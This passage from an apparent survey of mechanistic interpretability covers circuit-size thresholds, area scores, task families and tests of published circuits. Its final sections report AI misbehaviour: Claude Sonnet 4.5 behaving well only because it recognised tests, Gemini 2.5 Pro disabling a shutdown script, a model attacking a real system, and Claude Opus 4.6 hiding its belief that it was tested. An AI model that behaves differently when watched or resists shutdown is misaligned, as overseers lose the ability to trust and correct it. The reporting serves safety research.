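Researchers can avoid choosing a threshold by reporting best(k), the largest share of the behaviour that a circuit of size k recovers, for every k. In principle, readers can then use the full curve to find M_τ for any τ they choose. The curves also show which comparisons between models depend on the threshold. If one model's curve is never below another's, its smallest circuit is no larger at any threshold.

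In tests by He and colleagues on recalling capital cities, the threshold τ affects the circuit size of all three Qwen2.5 models, but the same model has the smallest circuit at each threshold. The model with 1.5 billion parameters needs one head at τ = 0.5 and two at 0.9 and 0.95. The models with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters both need two heads at 0.5 and three at 0.9 and 0.95.

In practice, researchers often condense the curve into a single score. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses two such scores. Let f(k) be the share of behaviour recovered by a circuit that keeps a fraction k of the network. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1:

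CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk.

A higher CPR is better, while the best possible CMD is 0. Researchers estimate both areas from a few circuit sizes. For example, *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) uses ten, from 0.1% to 100% of the network.

The two scores can rank methods differently when circuits exaggerate the behaviour. Suppose one method's circuits recover 90% at every size and another's recover 130%. The first method has a CPR of 0.9 and a CMD of 0.1, while the second has a CPR of 1.3 and a CMD of 0.3. The second method ranks higher on CPR but lower on CMD, where smaller values are better. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) reports that a method called MAttr had the best CPR and the worst CMD of the methods compared. Most of its lead on CPR came from circuits that recovered more than 100%.

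*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests using CPR to find circuits that perform a task well and CMD to explain everything the model does on the task, including behaviour that hurts performance. The combined standard is meant to explain the model, so CMD suits it better. A circuit that doubles the model's preference for the right name departs from the model's behaviour as much as one that removes that preference.

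Averaging over sizes also requires choosing how much each size counts. MIB's integrals weight equal ranges of k equally, so all circuits smaller than 1% of the network together account for only 1% of the range. Elimadi measured the area on a logarithmic scale, which gives each doubling of size the same weight. By that measure, the ordinary model scored better than the adversarially trained one, 0.87 to 0.60, even though it needed many more edges at 90% and 95%. Its advantage came from circuits of up to about 500 edges, none of which recovered more than 73% of the behaviour. On a linear scale, the same data give about 0.94 for the ordinary model and 0.96 for the adversarially trained one, so the ranking reverses. An area score therefore replaces the choice of a threshold with a choice of weights, which is easier to overlook. Publishing the curve avoids this, but doesn't settle which set of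 components to call the explanation.

### Choosing a cut-off for a reason

Researchers who need a single circuit can fix the threshold before they see the results. He and colleagues did this by recording seven thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.98, along with each claim. This practice stops an analyst from moving the threshold until the preferred circuit passes, and it makes results from different models easier to compare. But it gives no reason to think the chosen threshold is right. Two researchers could commit in advance to thresholds of 0.9 and 0.95, and the first would then report a circuit of three heads in GPT-2 small while the second would report four.

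The purpose of an explanation can provide a reason for choosing a particular tolerance. In the walking model, the published criterion for success is a motor neuron oscillation score that stays at 0.5 or above, which is meant to indicate a walking rhythm. By that criterion, the published circuit succeeded in all 32 draws. Of the two alternatives without neuron 1167, one succeeded in 31 draws and the other in all 32. For someone who wants to know which neurons can sustain a rhythm, excluding these alternatives because their average loss exceeds 0.05 seems hard to justify.

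The purpose also affects what to measure. Mahdavi and colleagues note that the published circuit reportedly keeps the rhythm, but that the rhythm's frequency no longer changes normally with the stimulus. A researcher studying how flies control their speed should reject the circuit, however well it scores on rhythm alone. Tying the tolerance to a purpose is probably the best available answer when the purpose is this concrete, but many interpretability studies aim only to understand the network. Even a clear purpose rarely determines one exact number. The 0.5 cut-off for a walking rhythm, for example, is partly a convention.

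Another possibility is to base the tolerance on variation between training runs. If retraining a model with a new seed changes its accuracy by three percentage points, it may seem excessive to demand that a circuit match one particular run to within one point. Across He and colleagues' ten Pythia runs, the range of accuracy was 8.5 points for indirect objects, 4.7 for matching verbs to their subjects, 2.4 for choosing "she" or "he", and 0.9 for continuing a repeated pattern. The rule would therefore produce a different tolerance for each task without anyone choosing it.

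However, the range depends heavily on which runs are available. Without seed 3, the range for indirect objects would shrink from 8.5 points to 3.1. A more basic problem is that variation between runs shows how much behaviour differs from one network to another, while a tolerance concerns how well an explanation fits one network. Two runs with the same accuracy may use different mechanisms, as seeds 2 and 5 do, and a rule based on their outputs wouldn't reflect that. Variation between runs is more useful for judging differences in circuit size. Since retraining alone produced circuits of one to five heads, a difference of one or two heads between two models is weak evidence that they differ by more than chance.

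### Replacing one set with many

Researchers can also weight every set by how well it performs, instead of asking which sets pass. Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, do this for a small network that predicts the features of animals. A mask specifies which units to keep and which to set to zero, and they measure how accurately the network performs the task under each mask. They treat all masks as equally likely beforehand and use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each mask given a correct answer. A unit that matters for the task is kept in most of the probable masks, while an irrelevant unit is kept in about half.

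This method gives every mask a weight based on its accuracy, so it needs a rule for turning accuracy into weight instead of a threshold. Under the ordinary Bayesian rule, a mask with 95% accuracy gets only about twice the weight of one with 50%. Nam and colleagues considered these weights too similar to be useful. They used the odds p/(1 − p) instead, where p is the accuracy, which gives the more accurate mask about 20 times the weight. They report that the results then agree better with other measures of the network's representations and behaviour.

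This choice can have a large effect. Suppose the OR network with its two copies of a bit is right 99% of the time if at least one copy remains and 50% of the time if neither does. Under the ordinary rule, the mask that removes both copies gets 14% of the total weight. With odds, it gets 0.3%, and the other three masks share the rest equally. The second distribution describes the redundancy well, because the network needs one copy but either will do. A single minimal set would include only one of the copies.

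But the distribution doesn't favour small sets. In this example, the mask that keeps both copies is as probable as the masks that keep only one. A researcher could favour smaller sets by, for instance, halving a mask's weight for each unit it keeps, but would then have to decide how much accuracy to give up for one fewer unit. Choosing a tolerance requires the same judgement.

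## The choice of tasks and inputs

The researcher also chooses the task family, which raises a similar objection. If the family is a single sentence, the output never changes, so even an empty representation meets the first three conditions, as long as the replacement values also come from the family. If the family instead contains every text that a language model can continue, the representation has to carry almost everything that affects any output, which may be nearly the whole network. Published explanations fall between these extremes, at a point the researcher chooses.

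### Why a larger family needs finer distinctions

*Beyond Task Success* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) proves an exact version of part of this objection. The paper concerns which differences between inputs a representation must preserve to be usable for a given set of tasks. A task is a function h that gives an answer h(x) for every input x, and H is a finite family of tasks. Two inputs are equivalent under H if every task in H has the same answer for both. A state s(x) is sufficient for H if s(x) alone determines the answer to every task in H. This is sufficiency in the statistical sense, not the ablation sense.

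The coarsest sufficient state records only which group of equivalent inputs x belongs to. It is sufficient because all inputs in a group have the same answers. No sufficient state s can be coarser, because if s(x) = s(x′), every answer worked out from s is the same for x and x′, so they belong to the same group.

Now let H₁ be part of a larger family H₂. If x and x′ are in the same group under H₂, every task in H₂ has the same answer for both, including every task in H₁. So they are also in the same group under H₁. Adding tasks to the family can therefore split groups but never merge them.

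For example, take the whole numbers from 0 to 11:

| Tasks in the family | Groups that the state must keep apart | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | {0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10}, {1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11} | 2 |
| The same, plus the remainder after dividing by 3 | {0, 6}, {1, 7}, {2, 8}, {3, 9}, {4, 10}, {5, 11} | 6 |
| The same, plus the number itself | Each number separately | 12 |

A state that kept only the remainder after dividing by 3 would treat 0 and 3 alike, so it would lose the fact that one is even and the other odd. The number of groups depends on which tasks are in the family as well as how many. Once the family includes the first two tasks, adding the remainder after dividing by 6 splits no groups, but adding the question "Is it above 5?" splits every pair and gives 12 groups.

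The combined standard's conditions must hold for every input and pair, so a representation that passes on a large family of inputs also passes on any smaller family inside it, provided that the replacement values stay the same. Enlarging the family therefore can't make the smallest passing representation smaller. This isn't guaranteed in experiments that report averages, because adding easy inputs can raise a failing circuit's average above the threshold.

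### What a state must keep and what a network uses

The proof shows which distinctions a state must preserve, not which ones a network causally uses. A network that reports whether a number is odd might represent all 12 numbers differently until its last layer, or store the answer twice and use only one copy. For a single task, the coarsest sufficient state is just the answer, like the minimal sufficient statistic for a network's output.

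Meng and colleagues showed that a representation can preserve every distinction and still be unusable. They reversibly scrambled the representations that a trained network had produced for a set of images, then trained new classifiers on the result. The classifiers' score stayed at 0.41 when they scrambled every representation the same way, but fell to 0.015 when they scrambled each one differently. No information was lost, and undoing the scrambling restored the original score.

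Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, found a similar gap between what information is available and how a network comes to carry it. Vakalis trained world models, which are networks that learn to predict how an environment changes, on a variable they could learn either from single frames or from changes over time. Either route was enough on its own, but when both were available, the network's state carried the variable through the single-frame route, even where removing the other route would have raised the training loss more. Vakalis couldn't tell from the task's requirements which route the network used, and had to remove one stream of information at a time to find out.

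### Circuits for rare and common words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* kept the task the same and varied only how common the words were. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again, so the model should give the target next. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from a single frequency band, based on how often they occurred in the models' training data. A fifth condition mixed the bands in proportion to frequency.

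The study used five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and drew three separate samples of prompts for each condition, which gave 75 circuits in all. The search algorithm removed a connection whenever replacing its signal with one from a corrupted prompt barely changed the output.

At first, the models seemed to use different circuits for different bands. On average, two circuits from different bands shared 37% to 76% of their combined connections, depending on the model. Circuits from the same band overlapped by one to three percentage points more. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also bigger.

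But these differences had little effect on what the circuits did. The researchers took the core of connections that all five conditions shared, added the connections found in only one condition, and measured how much accuracy improved on each condition. The other conditions gained 81% to 97% as much as the one the connections came from. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the shared core and the full circuits. In interchange interventions, copying internal state between bands worked as well as copying it within a band, to within 0.4 percentage points.

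Much of the variation came from the search itself. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three circuits for the same condition, but each circuit did about as well on the other two samples of prompts as on its own. The exhaustive searches of small networks had already found many circuits that passed the same test, and these results suggest that real language models also contain many such circuits.

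To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Separate ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. The circuits for the two rules shared only 21% of their connections, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement, again with frequency bands, also found that circuits transferred broadly.

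However, the transfer between bands was imperfect. In the largest model, circuits found on rare words scored 92% on common words, but circuits found on common words scored only 72% on rare ones. The researchers attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. Even so, someone who had studied only common words would have reported a circuit that works much worse on rare ones.

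Connections found in one condition also helped that condition more than the others, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. The researchers regard this as an artefact because it disappeared under zero ablation. But zero ablation reduced the three largest models' performance almost to chance, so there was little left to compare. The study also couldn't detect specialisation within a component or at particular positions in the prompt, because its circuits consist of connections between whole components.

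### Scoring by components or by connections

The same study shows that a circuit can seem to work across conditions because of how researchers score it. They often keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, even if the search selected only one of them. If the circuit includes one of a head's 100 outgoing connections, this scoring also keeps the other 99.

The core shared by all five conditions was 12% to 62% accurate, depending on the model, when the researchers kept only the selected connections. When they kept every connection from the same components, it was 51% to 99% accurate. The increase was 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. Someone scoring by components could therefore conclude that a small core explains the behaviour on every band, although most of the performance comes from connections outside that core.

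### Inputs on which the indirect-object circuit fails

Changing word frequency doesn't alter the structure of a prompt. Studies of indirect object identification have tried other changes, which had more serious consequences for the published circuit.

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which three published circuits differed most from the full models. They combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 sources of replacement values and measured the KL divergence between circuit and model, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. For the indirect-object circuit, the divergence averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64 in the worst case. Many of the worst cases involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. They suggest that components outside the circuit may be inactive in most contexts but respond to romantic ones. By contrast,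 a circuit for completing a range of years with a later year gave the same top answer as the model even in its ten worst cases.

This test was harder than the one the indirect-object circuit was meant to pass. The circuit was intended to explain only the choice between two names, but KL divergence depends on the model's probabilities for every possible next token, and the replacement values could come from sentences with a different object and place as well as different names. The dependence on romantic objects is still informative, because the object should not matter under the three-step procedure.

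Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, repeated the right name instead, a change that Wang and colleagues had already found to cause errors in the full model. They added, for instance, that Mary was happy, just before John gives away the drink. Both names then occur twice, so a procedure that removes repeated names has nothing left to output. The table compares the average logit difference D in the model and in the published circuit:

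| Occurrences of the right name | D in the model | D in the circuit | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit does better than the model on prompts that its supposed algorithm can't solve. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. In the published circuit, the heads that detect duplicates receive information only from the second "John", and mean ablation removes the information they would have received from the second "Mary". The circuit therefore always suppresses "John", whether or not "Mary" is also repeated. This could not show up on the original prompts, which repeat only the wrong name.

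Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the altered prompts and found all the original components again, with some extra connections from the additional words. The list of components therefore generalised better than the explanation of what those components do.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) found a separate circuit for each prompt by tracing which earlier signals make each head attend to a particular word. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups according to whether the right name came first or second. In Pythia-160m, they formed smaller groups according to the prompt's wording.

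One name-mover head in GPT-2 small took part in both groups but received different signals in each. When the right name came second, four earlier heads marked it with a signal that Franco and colleagues' method labelled "second item in a parallel pair", and the name mover responded to that signal. When the right name came first, that signal couldn't mark it, and the name mover relied on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these labels, so they are only suggestive. Franco and colleagues also didn't test whether a circuit from one group would work on prompts from the other.

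### Averages that describe no input

Most searches average each component's effect over a dataset's prompts. Erramilli warns in *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) that this can blend distinct mechanisms into a result that describes none of them. Suppose head A adds 4 to D on half the sentences and nothing on the rest, while head B does the reverse. Each head's average effect is 2, which suggests that both contribute moderately on every sentence, when each actually adds either 4 or nothing. A head that adds 4 on half the sentences and subtracts 4 on the others has an average effect of 0, so a search based on averages would discard it.

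Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately produced this kind of blend. They gave Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct addition problems and prompts that list which object is in which box, then leave the model to fill in the contents of one box. They searched for circuits on each kind of prompt separately and on an equal mixture of the two, always keeping 5% of the connections.

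| Prompts used to find the circuit | Share recovered on addition | Share recovered on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 92% | −17% |
| Boxes only | 12% | 60% |
| Half of each | 92% | 70% |

The mixed circuit is largely a combination of two mechanisms, since 98% of its connections also appear in one or both of the single-task circuits. It still looks like a good explanation of both tasks, and a minimality test wouldn't reveal the combination, because removing the parts that serve only addition would make the circuit fail on half the family.

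Circuits can also differ within a single task. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, searched for a circuit for each sentence in a subject–verb agreement task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups with almost no overlap, depending on the sentence template. Wu, Tonin and Cevher argue that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task may be impractical because people can express the task in countless templates.

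Low overlap alone is weak evidence for this conclusion, since the frequency-band circuits also looked different but worked on one another's prompts. Rai and colleagues tested transfer by varying the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and comparing 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86, transfer succeeded in only one direction, and in 7 it failed in both. For example, the Qwen2.5-7B circuit for retrieving the first item in a list of boxes recovered 93% of the behaviour for the first item but only 27% for the eighth. So some differences between circuits matter, and researchers need transfer tests to identify them.

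### What the family is for

Defenders of the standard can accept that the family is chosen but deny that the choice is arbitrary. The psychologist Denis Hilton, quoted in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026), held that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than". *Why this and not that?* (2025) draws on a similar idea from the philosopher Peter Lipton, who held that an explanation of why P happened and not Q should contrast the causes of P with the absence of corresponding causes of Q. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" fits this pattern because it measures how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John". Someone who asks why the model prefers "Mary" to "the" needs different inputs and may find a different circuit, without contradicting the first result.

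An explanation can reasonably depend on the question it answers, such as why a model prefers "Mary" to "John". But this contrast doesn't determine the range of inputs. A researcher can ask the question about 15 templates or about all English sentences, and Franco and colleagues' results suggest that the answer in GPT-2 small varies even with the order of the names. A phrase such as "the indirect-object circuit" doesn't specify that range, and readers are likely to assume that it is wider than the one tested.

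Researchers can also fix the family in advance and hold some of it out for testing. Zhao recommends combining patching with tests on held-out families of prompts, and warns that an explanation may cover only a narrow dataset. New sentences from the original templates would not have exposed the circuit's behaviour when the right name is repeated, so researchers should hold out whole templates or types of sentence. Sampling can't establish a claim about every input. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that about 1,050 random inputs are enough to put an upper limit, with 95% confidence, on the error for 99% of a family. The limit doesn't cover the remaining 1% or inputs from outside the family.

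As with alignment maps, an explanation may fail on held-out prompts only because the network handles those prompts differently. But researchers can make almost any explanation pass by narrowing the family of prompts after a failure, just as they can by relaxing the tolerance.

As a partial remedy, Rai and colleagues estimate how much each connection contributes on each prompt, group prompts with similar patterns, and search for a circuit in each group. The groups then depend on the network's activity as well as the researcher's idea of the task. But the researcher still chooses the initial prompts and how finely to divide them, and Rai and colleagues treat the groups only as hypotheses about different mechanisms.

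Another proposal is to put more trust in whatever stays the same across families. The frequency-band study partly supports this. Of the connections that all five conditions shared, 57% to 82% appeared in every repeated search, compared with 1% to 2% of those found in only one condition. The shared connections also disproportionately involved attention heads that earlier work had linked to copying.

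However, a component may recur because almost every task needs it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that circuits made of whole components overlap even between tasks as different as addition and ARC, a set of science questions, while circuits made of individual neurons are specific to their tasks. A recurring component may also do different things in different contexts, as the name mover in GPT-2 small seems to. Recurrence is therefore better evidence that a component matters than that a researcher has described its role correctly.

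Requiring a connection to appear in every condition can also exclude too much. In the largest Pythia model, the connections found in all five conditions kept only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy, while those found in at least three kept nearly all of it. This is probably because the model has several routes to the same answer and each search keeps a different selection of them.

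## Whether the standard is too demanding

People who call the standard too demanding may mean that almost no published explanation meets it, that large networks have no small explanations, or that researchers can do useful work without such explanations. Each complaint needs different evidence. The standard may still be worth aiming at if no explanation has met it yet, but not if none could. Even if researchers could meet it, their effort might be better spent elsewhere.

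### How published circuits fare

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested six circuits. Two came from transformers compiled from programs, so the correct circuit was known. The other four came from trained transformers. GPT-2 small contains the indirect-object circuit and a "greater-than" circuit, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. An induction circuit and a circuit that predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation came from smaller models.

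Each circuit faced three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often. A circuit fails if there is good evidence that it beats the model on less than 40% or more than 60% of inputs.
- **Independence:** once an experimenter removes the circuit, the scores of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
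- **Minimality:** removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing a useless one. For comparison, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and assumed that these were useless.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of "x" (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reversing a list (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
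| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The four circuits from trained models were still far better than chance. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits with 30%. Removing any of the four also did more damage than removing the same number of connections from outside that circuit.

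A circuit can fail the equivalence test and still be sufficient, because the test counts how often the circuit beats the model and ignores by how much. A circuit that always scores 0.01 below the model fails, although that gap would be within most tolerances. A circuit passes if it scores 2 above the model on half the inputs and 2 below on the rest, although it never matches the model. Passing is also weak evidence, since it means only that the test found no clear sign of failure. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real failure.

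Later results are mixed. He and colleagues confirmed the exact size of some very small circuits, but their test let the rest of the network keep working. Even the circuits in OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers fall short of full causal scrubbing. Leo Gao, the first author on that work, writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics researchers can devise.

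These failures don't show that the standard is unreasonable. The compiled circuits passed every test, so the standard can be met. Some of the failures also look fixable. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's connections, and about a fifth of the indirect-object circuit's, with little loss of faithfulness. Those circuits failed minimality because they included unnecessary connections, which a better search could leave out. The equivalence results are more worrying, because both compiled circuits passed and all four circuits from trained networks failed. Trained networks may spread their behaviour over more parts than a small circuit can include.

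### Disclosing assumptions

Researchers who can't meet the standard can at least state what their causal claims assume, an idea that Lin and Liu (2026) borrow from econometrics in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for a measured effect to support a causal claim. For patching, one is that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway. In the three-unit network, copying along (1, 1, 0) violates this assumption and still gives a perfect score, so researchers can't use a good patching score to confirm that the assumption holds.

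Lin and Liu audited ten prominent papers, including the one that introduced the indirect-object circuit. None had a section listing its identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. None included a test that could have falsified a core assumption, though three examined how sensitive their results were. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separating it from the assumptions the claim needed, and three more did so in part. The other two, which did separate the score from the assumptions, were both about how such scores can mislead.

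Two coders then assessed 30 papers and again found no section dedicated to assumptions, but they saw only each paper's abstract and a few details such as its title and year. An abstract has no room for such a section, so a count of zero was almost guaranteed. The coders also disagreed about how much the abstracts disclosed, with agreement of 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The audit of ten papers is better evidence because it covered the main text, although Lin and Liu chose the papers by hand and a single coder assessed them.

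They propose that a paper should:

1. say in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim or only reports an association;
2. name the strategy that supports any causal claim;
3. list its assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each;
4. test each core assumption, show how sensitive the results are to it, or say what finding would count against it;
5. explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

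Lin and Liu's proposal is much less demanding than the four conditions, because researchers can disclose that their circuit is probably incomplete. Lin and Liu acknowledge that it could also encourage box-ticking. It would have required Wang and colleagues, in their paper on the indirect-object circuit, to list the assumption that the circuit contains every route to the answer. Their paper had no such list, but they tested for missing routes and reported that the circuit failed their hardest test. Readers learn more from that result than from a formal statement of the assumption.

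### Whether small explanations exist

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that complex systems resist the compression that mechanistic explanations require. If they are right about large networks, better methods won't produce such explanations.

A counting argument gives this view some support. There are 2ᴺ strings of N bits, but fewer than 2ᴺ⁻¹⁹ descriptions that are at least 20 bits shorter, so no code can shorten more than about one string in 500,000 by 20 bits or more. A network with a trillion 16-bit parameters is a string of 16 trillion bits, and almost no strings of that length can be shortened by even 20 bits.

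But trained networks are not a random sample of possible networks. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network can generalise only to the extent that it has learned regularities in its training data, and regularities make compression possible. For example, an equation and the starting conditions can replace a very long table of an ideal pendulum's position at every moment. A network trained on random labels can memorise them, but it can't generalise because the labels contain no regularities to learn.

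Networks that generalise should therefore be compressible to some degree, but the result could still be enormous. Compressing a trillion parameters by a factor of a thousand leaves a billion. The compressed version might also be unintelligible, since, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, a zip file isn't obviously easier to understand than the original. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if people can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn. They call this premise the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and present it as a conjecture.

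The standard requires only a small representation that explains one behaviour over one task family, not a compressed description of the whole network. An otherwise incompressible network could contain many such representations. This reply works for identifying indirect objects, but it is less reassuring for a behaviour such as deception, which may take many forms and draw on much of what the network has learned.

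### Legible structure and a long tail

Google DeepMind's interpretability team takes a middle position in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team suspects that networks have some legible structure, which accounts for the main factors in their behaviour, and a long tail of increasingly messy heuristics that also matter for performance.

If so, whether a small explanation exists depends on the tolerance. Suppose, as an invented example, that the best circuit with k components misses a share 1/√k of the behaviour. Then recovering 90% of the behaviour takes 100 components, recovering 99% takes 10,000, and recovering 99.9% takes a million. Researchers could find a compact explanation at 90% and still be right that none exists at 99.9%.

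Sparse autoencoders provide some evidence of a long tail. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much a language model's performance drops when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the model's state at one layer. Performance usually fell to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Over a year later, Google DeepMind's team wrote that the errors showed no sign of going away. They added that larger autoencoders pick up concepts that smaller ones had left in the error, which suggests that the missing part isn't just noise.

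However, some of the apparent mess may have no function. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain why even a perfect list of features might not let researchers read a network like a computer program. A transformer's residual stream has too few dimensions to keep all its features separate, so unrelated features end up connected. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120° apart, but writing a value of 1 along one direction then also puts −0.5 along each of the others. If the units that read those directions ignore negative values, the extra connections do nothing, but they still appear in a list of the network's weights. If researchers could identify and remove such connections, they might be left with a much simpler network.

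Other recent evidence is more encouraging. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers misread early evidence as showing that neurons mix unrelated concepts. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves, about 90% of the halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Many apparent mixtures had a common origin. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

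Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job. Even if the percentages hold up, they describe how easy each neuron is to understand, not how many neurons an explanation needs. A model of this size has more than a million neurons, and a behaviour could depend on thousands of them even if each is easy to understand. Such neurons would have shorter descriptions, which makes an explanation smaller if researchers measure size by description length but not if they count components.

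*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) bears more directly on compression. Its method replaces a network's internal representations with ones that a formula generates, and the network's behaviour stays largely the same. The formula builds on tensor product representations, which combine a vector for each item with a vector for the item's role, then add the results:

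state ≈ item₁ ⊗ role₁ + item₂ ⊗ role₂ + ...

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. In a list of letters, the items could be the letters and the roles could be their positions. With 26 letter vectors and six position vectors, the formula can generate a state for each of the roughly 309 million lists of six letters. Because the method puts these states back into the network, it also tests whether the network can use them, which a probe doesn't. But it compresses only the states, and the network's own layers still turn them into an answer.

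Large language models also show evidence of compact structure. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* (2026) reports that Anthropic used a tool called the Jacobian lens to find a sparse "workspace" of concepts that a model can put into words. This workspace causally carries multi-step reasoning, while the model also does other, more automatic processing. This fits the idea of a legible core within a larger and messier network.

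The evidence therefore supports small explanations of some behaviours at a generous tolerance. Nobody has shown whether such explanations exist at a strict tolerance for the broad behaviours of a large model.

### Results without a full explanation

Google DeepMind's team gave up the goal of completely reverse engineering networks because progress had been disappointing and they thought they could have more impact by pursuing other goals. Their main aim is for artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) to turn out well. They recommend choosing a problem that matters for this aim, finding a measurable "proxy task" on current models, and trying the simplest methods first. They regard ambitious work as "one bet among several" and don't want it to stop.

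The critics' leading example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but this was because it had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood little about how the model recognised a test.

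*Circuits Updates* (Anthropic, 2025) reports another useful partial explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when a user stated a harmful purpose. The researchers traced the drop to an interaction between features for harm and refusal, which made certain attention heads attend less to the right answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%. One feature thus gave strong control over the behavior, although some errors remained unexplained and nobody had shown that the feature was the smallest sufficient representation.

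Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behavior without looking inside the network. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, Google DeepMind's team read its written reasoning and found that the model was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. After the team stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

These cases show that useful work doesn't require an explanation that meets all four conditions, but they don't show that it can do without causal evidence. The 8% figure for Sonnet 4.5 is informative only if the vector removed the model's awareness of being tested and did little else. If the vector also carried concepts related to misbehaviour, the steering could have caused the behaviour it seemed to reveal. Google DeepMind's team raise this possibility and say researchers need to check for it, though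 they doubt that it happened here. They advise testing an explanation by using it to predict what an intervention will do and then trying the intervention, which is similar to controllability.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main goal used to be to fully understand networks' mechanisms, but that it now gives more attention to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that recent models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Another is that models misbehaved in a series of incidents, and investigators needed to know why.

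The second reason makes natural mediation more important. An investigator who asks why a model attacked a real system wants to know what produced that decision in that run. Finding a direction that could have produced the same attack under strong steering wouldn't explain this. But the investigator may not need the smallest representation, or one that works across a whole task family.

A method can be useful while falling far short of the standard, as one of Anthropic's newer tools shows. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one language model to describe an internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. The training doesn't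 explicitly reward faithful descriptions, and a good reconstruction doesn't show that the model uses the information described, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods.

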